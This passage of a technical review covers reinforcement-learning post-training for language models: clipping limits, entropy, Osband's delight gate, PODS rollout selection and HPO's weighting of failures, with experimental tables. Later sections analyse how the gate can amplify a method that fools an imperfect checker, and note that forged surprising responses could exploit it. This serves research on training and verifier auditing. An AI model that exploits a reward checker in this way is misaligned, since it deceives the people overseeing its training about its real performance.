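Clipping exists because reused rollouts come from an older policy, and small errors can add up over a long answer. Qi and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated improvement from an update can be wrong by up to 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the maximum number of tokens in the rollout and D is the largest amount of probability that has moved at any one position. At 1,000 tokens, this worst-case error is below 1 only if D is below about 0.0007. The error is probably much smaller in practice, but the danger is real, since removing the limit made a GRPO gradient about 200 times as long in the measurements described earlier.

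Separate upper and lower limits also have some theoretical support. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a bound on how many samples a simplified PPO with such limits needs to learn a nearly optimal policy, if it solves each round's optimisation problem accurately enough.

The two limits have opposite effects on entropy, which measures the variety in a model's output. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how language models distribute probability. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. At such positions, the tokens that hit either limit are mostly unlikely. The upper limit lowers entropy by stopping successes from raising these tokens' probabilities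 further, while the lower limit preserves entropy by stopping failures from reducing them further.

To test this, Park and colleagues copied a model after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by more than twice as much as the lower limit raised it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each limit switched off in turn. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs, in per cent.

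| Limits | pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both at ε = 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit helped the model solve more problems over many attempts, but it may also have made training less reliable. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation of pass@32 across runs rose from 1.2 to 11.3 points.

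Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, removed both clipping limits and found that training remained stable when they made only a few updates per batch. On mathematics, this version ranked second among their clipping settings in both average accuracy and pass@64. More updates per batch raised the training reward but added less than one point to accuracy on mathematics tests and lowered pass@64. Making fewer updates per batch may therefore be a simple way to protect unlikely tokens, although it requires more rollouts for the same number of updates.

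Higher entropy does not always mean better results. Park and colleagues found a strong correlation between entropy and pass@32 across 15 combinations of limits. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations on most benchmarks, and accuracy on a programming test was lower when entropy was higher. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping lowers entropy even when rewards are random, but that this reduction alone does not improve performance.

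Raising the upper limit may also only delay the loss of variety. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes one practitioner's five attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. An entropy bonus either failed to stop the collapse or led to incoherent text. Raising the upper limit delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

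The fifth attempt kept an upper limit of 1.28 and added the Clip-Cov filter. For each token, the filter multiplies the token's probability minus the average probability by its advantage minus the average advantage. It then drops the update for the 0.02% of tokens with the highest products. An unlikely token in a success has a below-average probability and an above-average advantage, so its product is negative and Clip-Cov keeps its update. Entropy fluctuated at first, then declined slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750, and the model kept improving on simple questions. Verma warns that the same filter did not prevent every collapse in other projects.

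## Rules designed to keep surprising successes

Most of the filters described so far shrink surprising successes along with surprising failures. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) studies a rule that mainly shrinks the failures. The setting is distributed training, where the machines that generate rollouts may run an outdated policy or buggy code, or compute slightly different probabilities from the machine that updates the policy. These faults produce actions that are unlikely under the current policy, and many of these actions fail.

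### The delight gate

The rule starts from an action's surprisal, ℓ = −log π(a | s), which is large when the current policy gives the action a low probability. Osband calls the product of the surprisal and the advantage A the action's delight. The rule multiplies the action's ordinary contribution to the gradient by a gate, the sigmoid of delight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−Aℓ/η))

Osband sets the temperature η to 1. The gate then equals 1/(1 + p^c) after a success and p^c/(1 + p^c) after a failure, where p is the action's probability and c is the size of its advantage. The table uses a baseline of 0.5, so every advantage is 0.5 or −0.5.

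| Action | Probability | Delight | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare success | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Rare failure | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| Common success | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Common failure | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.49 |

Common actions keep about half of their contribution whether they succeed or fail, which has the same effect as a smaller step size. For an action with a probability of 0.0001, a success would keep 99% of its contribution and a failure would keep 1%.

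Osband, who introduced the rule in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026), explained that a policy already avoids an unlikely action, so making it even less likely after a failure achieves little. Making it more likely after a success also gives the policy more chances to learn from it.

The gate's effect depends heavily on the baseline. If one rollout among 64 succeeds and the baseline is the group's mean reward, the success has an advantage of 0.98 and each failure one of −0.016. In a failure, a token with a probability of 0.01 has a gate of 0.48, so the gate barely distinguishes rare failures from common ones, because the baseline has already made their advantages small. In the success, the same probability gives a gate of 0.99, while a probability of 0.9 gives 0.53. When successes are rare, the main effect is therefore to give a success's unlikely tokens about twice the weight of its likely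 ones. PPO's clip, by contrast, leaves unlikely tokens the least room to increase in probability.

The gate slows learning only slightly in the earlier two-action example. With the success rate as the baseline, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% takes about 99 units of time with the gate, compared with 95 for the ordinary policy gradient.

The rule also shifts some weight towards hard prompts, though far less than MaxRL does. Osband shows that, with a baseline of zero and one action per prompt, the rule raises the average of log(1 + p) instead of the average success rate, p. A prompt with a success rate of 1% then gets about 1.9 times the weight of one with a rate of 90%. MaxRL's objective, log p, would give it 90 times the weight.

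### Why the gate needs to know the outcome

Osband proves that a gate based only on an action's probability can't keep rare successes while removing rare failures. Such a gate gives a success and a failure with the same probability p the same weight, q(p). If q(p) approaches 0 as p does, the gate removes both. If q(p) stays above some positive number, the gate keeps both. The delight gate can separate them because it also uses the sign of the advantage. For any fixed c > 0, as p approaches 0, the weight on a success, 1/(1 + p^c), approaches 1, while the weight on a failure, p^c/(1 + p^c), approaches 0.

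This argument applies to any filter that drops rollouts just because the current policy would be unlikely to produce them. It does not apply to DeepSeek-V3.2's filter, which drops such rollouts only if their advantage is negative.

A rule could discard every failure, so the proof doesn't show that surprisal is necessary. For a gate that keeps some failures, Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that a sigmoid of the advantage alone would shrink all equally bad failures by the same factor, however rare they were. If the gate also uses surprisal, a failure's weight falls towards zero as the action becomes rarer.

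One example of the gate's benefit uses three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with a probability of only 1% for the best action and 94% for the worst. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the second-best action takes over first. The policy still occasionally picks the worst action, which keeps the average reward below 0.9, so the second-best action continues to be reinforced. Even with exact gradients, training needs more than 7,000 steps to move from the second-best action to the best one, but it needs far fewer with the gate.

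Mei and Osband prove that the gated rule converges to the best policy when every situation has its own parameters. The rule can settle on a worse policy when situations share parameters, as in a neural network, and Mei and Osband give an exact counterexample. A small network trained on digits nevertheless recovered from bad starting points faster with the gate than without it.

The gate also reduces noise. Each failure pushes the parameters partly in a direction unrelated to the true gradient. Osband shows that if a fixed share of actions comes from a faulty source, this noise persists under the ordinary rule however good the policy becomes. In the same setting, the gate multiplies each wrong action's squared noise by at most the action's probability, so a wrong action with probability 0.0001 keeps at most a ten-thousandth of its squared noise. But this result is about policies that already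 succeed most of the time.

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) compares the ordinary rule with one that skips failures, using an example with one right action and many wrong ones. When the policy succeeds 1% of the time and the baseline is fixed at a value such as 0.5, the ordinary rule needs on the order of 10,000 rollouts to find the right direction. A learner that skips failures needs only one success, and about 300 rollouts give it a 95% chance of finding one. Most of this advantage disappears if the baseline is close to the success rate, because failures then add little noise. The example also makes every success identical, whereas a real solution contains many irrelevant choices.

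### Digits chosen by an outdated policy

Osband's first experiment in the distributed-training paper treats digit recognition as a reinforcement learning task. A small network takes in an image and picks one of the ten digits. It receives a reward of 1 if the digit is right, but it never receives the correct label. To simulate a slow distributed system, a copy of the network from up to 1,000 gradient steps earlier picks the digits.

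The standard remedy for outdated data is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by the probability ratio between the current policy and the old one. Osband supplied the exact probabilities, which real systems often lack. The table gives the error after 10,000 steps with a delay of 1,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 90% |
| Exact importance weights | about 8% |
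| Delight gate | about 2% |

Random guessing would also give a 90% error. With shorter delays, the error with importance weights fell to 3%, while the error with the gate never exceeded 2%.

Old data can outweigh the useful updates. Suppose the current policy gives the right digit a probability of 90%, while the old copy still guesses at random. The baseline in this experiment is the current success probability, so a success has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure has one of −0.9. Failures are also nine times as common, so their advantages add up to 81 times those of the successes in magnitude. Nearly all of that weight goes to digits the current policy already avoids. The gate reduces the ratio to about three.

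Importance weights balance the two sides exactly on average, but the updates are noisy because they depend mostly on the few right guesses. The weights also shrink some useful successes. If the old policy chose the right digit with a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.01, the success keeps a tenth of its weight, while the gate would keep 99%.

When Osband set the baseline to zero in this experiment, so that failures had no effect, uncorrected training did about as well as the gate. Ignoring failures was therefore enough, so the experiment doesn't show that surprisal is what matters. Successes also weren't rare, because even an untrained network is right about 10% of the time.

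### Reversing sequences

Osband then trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to output a sequence of tokens in reverse order. With two possible tokens, a random policy gets a sequence of length H right with probability 1/2^H. If c is the share of the sequence that is correct before the first error, the reward is

κc + (1 − κ) · (1 if the whole sequence is correct, otherwise 0)

The model gets credit for partial progress when κ = 1. When κ = −1, it earns 1 for a perfect sequence but loses points for partial progress. Each step used ten responses to each of ten prompts, with the mean reward for the prompt as the baseline.

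Osband compared the gate with an importance-weighted policy gradient, PPO, and PMPO, which uses only the sign of the advantage. All of them used the same baseline, and Osband tuned PPO and PMPO separately for each kind of fault.

The rare-discovery test used sequences of five tokens with κ = −1. A random policy earns about −0.13 on average. It can raise this to zero by always getting the first token wrong, but then it no longer finds perfect sequences by itself. Osband therefore replaced a small share of the responses with perfect ones. At 0.1%, a perfect response appeared about every ten steps, and only the gated method made meaningful progress within 1,000 steps. PPO and PMPO needed at least about 1%, or one perfect response per step.

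Near misses may explain much of this difference. A response with four correct tokens earns −0.8, so the ordinary rule makes all of its correct tokens less likely. If the other nine responses earn zero and the first correct token has a probability of 0.01, the gate reduces that token's penalty to about 4% of normal. A perfect response in the same group would keep 98% of its update for that token.

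The test shows how well a method learns from a discovery, not whether it can make one, since Osband supplied the perfect responses.

The reward-corruption test used ten tokens and gave credit for partial progress. With a fixed probability, a coin flip replaced a response's reward with 0 or 1. The gated method's error stayed low at corruption rates up to about 1%, and at 1% it was substantially lower than the other methods' error.

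This is weak evidence about false successes. The other methods had high error across the whole range of corruption rates, so much of the gap probably reflects the gated method's faster learning in general. Partial credit also gave the model plenty of correct feedback. The coin flips were unrelated to what the model wrote, so they didn't favour any particular wrong answer. Under an ordinary policy gradient, errors of this kind would shrink the expected update by only 1%.

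The combined test is more informative. It penalised partial progress and used policies up to 30 steps old. A bug replaced 0.3% of responses with all zeros, and coin flips replaced 1% of rewards. Osband also supplied perfect responses, which made up 0.1% of the total. The coin flips alone gave a reward of 1 to about 0.5% of responses, so once the policy had stopped finding perfect sequences itself, there were about five false successes for each real one.

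The gated method still reached almost zero error on five-token sequences within 2,000 steps. PMPO took 5,000 steps, and PPO's error stayed above 10%. Osband then trained new models on sequences of other lengths with the same settings. The table shows the longest sequence length each method had solved after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Longest length solved |
|---|---|
| Delight gate | about 13 |
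| PMPO | about 8 |
| PPO | about 5 |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | about 3.5 |

Most coin flips probably fell on the policy's usual responses, whose tokens have low surprisal. The gate therefore kept only about half of those false updates, while it kept nearly all of the update for the unlikely tokens in a perfect response. The perfect responses also followed one rule that the model could learn, whereas the false successes had no consistent pattern. An attacker could remove both advantages by forging responses that are surprising and resemble one another.

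Osband describes all these experiments as controlled diagnostics. None of them used a complete distributed system with separate machines generating rollouts and learning at the same time. Each single-fault run took less than two minutes on one CPU, so it is uncertain whether the results carry over to large language models.

### When a surprising success is false

Osband considers "false delight" the rule's main failure mode. If an unlikely action receives a high reward by chance, by checker error or by exploiting the reward rule, the gate opens as it does for a real discovery. For an action with a probability of 0.0001 and a baseline of 0.5, one wrong label raises the gate from 0.01 to 0.99.

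Suppose one slot machine always pays $1, and another pays $50 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, for an average of $0.50. If the policy plays the second machine 1% of the time, the baseline is about $1. Under the ordinary rule, a win on the second machine contributes about 49 and a loss about −1, for an average of −0.50 per play, so the policy learns to avoid that machine. The gate keeps almost all of each win but only 1% of each loss. This raises the average to +0.48, so the policy learns to play the second machine, even though it pays less on average.

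The same can happen with binary rewards. Suppose a policy's usual method gives the right answer half of the time. The policy uses a second method 1% of the time, and this method is always wrong, but the checker accepts its answer 20% of the time. An ordinary policy gradient makes the second method less likely. The gate instead raises its probability to about 5% and keeps it there, assuming very large batches and no other methods to choose from.

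On a harder problem, where the usual method always fails, even the ordinary rule would reinforce the method that fools the checker. The gate therefore adds the most harm when correct answers are fairly common, because it suppresses the failures that would otherwise expose a bad method.

Osband tested this on the digits by adding random noise to the reward whenever the network answered 0. The gated rule outperformed the ordinary one as long as the noise had a standard deviation below 1, which is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Near 1, the gated rule's performance collapsed, while the ordinary rule's declined only gradually. When every answer had the same amount of noise, the two rules declined together.

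No calculation based on a single reward and the policy's probabilities can tell a real discovery from a lucky draw. Osband suggests using repeated trials or a learned reward model instead. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) similarly show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when checkers are imperfect, what a training procedure normally observes is not enough, in general, to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some answers separately. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Auditing is worth the effort because wrongly accepted answers often do more damage than wrongly rejected ones, as Rad and colleagues found.

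Osband recommends limiting advantages, capping surprisal and watching the samples with the most delight for checker errors. The suggested cap on surprisal is 20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, so it would not affect most forged answers. Limiting advantages would stop the $50 jackpot but not a false reward of 1. Watching the samples with the most delight seems more useful, because they have a large influence on training and there are few of them to check when successes are rare.

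### Training only on the extremes

The same scores can also be used to select which samples to train on. In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband keeps only the 3% of samples with the most delight, or three images from each batch of 100. This discards typical samples and keeps outliers, as long as their advantages are positive. On the digits, the method worked almost as well as the full gate, with about a hundredth of the gradient computations needed to reach the same error. Keeping a fixed 3% was too strict when the sequence task had many possible tokens. The method was also more sensitive than the full gate to errors in the delight scores.

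Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, select rollouts by reward instead. Generating rollouts is easy to parallelize, while updating the model takes much more memory. Their method, PODS, therefore generates n rollouts for a prompt but trains only on the subset of m rollouts with the greatest variance in reward.

The best subset always consists of the k highest rewards and the m − k lowest, for some k, so a program can find it by sorting the rewards and trying each k. The trimmed mean instead discards the highest and lowest rewards. With binary rewards, PODS keeps equal numbers of successes and failures if it can. If fewer than m/2 rollouts succeeded, it keeps all the successes and fills the remaining places with failures.

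Suppose one rollout among 64 succeeds and PODS keeps 16. A random choice of 16 would lose the success three times out of four, but PODS always keeps it. PODS then recomputes the advantages within the subset, which lowers the success's advantage from 7.94 to 3.87. But the update averages over 16 rollouts instead of 64, so the success contributes about twice as much as it would in an update on all 64. PODS also keeps a lone false success and increases its contribution by the same amount.

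Xu and colleagues tested PODS on mathematics and chemistry problems, using models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In all six settings, PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO did.

In the four settings with a single GPU, PODS generated 32 to 64 rollouts per prompt, while GRPO generated only 8 or 16. Part of PODS's advantage may therefore come from generating more rollouts. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 contains at least one success 47% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of 16. In the other two settings, both methods generated 512 rollouts and PODS trained on 128 of them. The speed-up there was 1.7, so selection helps even without extra rollouts.

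These tasks don't test very rare successes, because the model also earned points for formatting its answers correctly. On grade-school mathematics, Xu and colleagues found that the greatest-variance rule did better than selecting at random, selecting evenly spaced rewards or selecting only the highest rewards. They attribute the weakness of the last rule to the loss of negative feedback. With binary rewards, that rule would select only successes from any group with at least m of them, and the model would learn nothing from that group.

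### How much weight failures should have

*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of failures more directly. Hysteretic Policy Optimization gives full weight to rollouts with positive advantages and multiplies the updates from the others by a factor α between 0 and 1. Like Dr. GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation. It also divides every answer's update by the average answer length, whereas GRPO divides by that answer's own length.

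The table shows the final reward and average answer length in tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to diagnose faults in 5G networks.

| Training | Reward | Length |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (failures ignored) | 0.71 | 16 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| α = 1 (failures at full weight) | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive α | 0.84 | 686 |
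| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Both extremes did worse than the values in between. When training ignored failures, the model stopped reasoning and gave very short answers, probably because wrong guesses weren't penalised. With α = 1, the reward was about the same as GRPO's, so the change in length normalisation alone can't explain the gain.

The adaptive version sets α to the number of positive advantages divided by the number of negative ones, with a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 1. α is therefore 0.4 when fewer than about 29% of the nonzero advantages are positive, and 1 when positive advantages are at least as common as negative ones.

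In each group, the negative advantages add up to the same size as the positive ones. Failures therefore can't dominate a sparse-reward update merely because there are so many of them, which is the reason Sana and colleagues give. By the earlier calculation, failures supply only a fraction p of the expected gradient. Changing α from 1 to 0 would shorten the expected gradient by just 1% at a success rate of 1%, but by half at a success rate of 50%. α should therefore matter most once successes are fairly common.

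The results on the Countdown arithmetic puzzles fit this reading. For the smallest model on the harder, four-number puzzles, where successes were rarest, the adaptive version scored 0.17 after 200 steps and GRPO scored 0.19. After 1,000 steps, the adaptive version scored 0.23 and GRPO 0.20. The largest early gain was on the same puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.54 after 200 steps with the adaptive version and 0.40 with GRPO. By 1,000 steps, both methods had reached 0.58.

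Osband warns that a rule that skips failures can discard evidence about rare catastrophic mistakes. The delight gate has the same weakness, and it suppresses more severe mistakes more strongly. If an action has a probability of 0.001, a failure with an advantage of −1 keeps a thousandth of its update, but one with an advantage of −10 keeps only about 10⁻³⁰. Osband advises keeping advantages close to 1 in size, which avoids the most extreme suppression.

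The gate may be less likely than α = 0 to produce very short answers. It gives common failures about the same weight as common successes, so it would penalize careless guessing normally once such guessing became common. The sequence-reversal task couldn't test this, because every correct answer had a fixed length.
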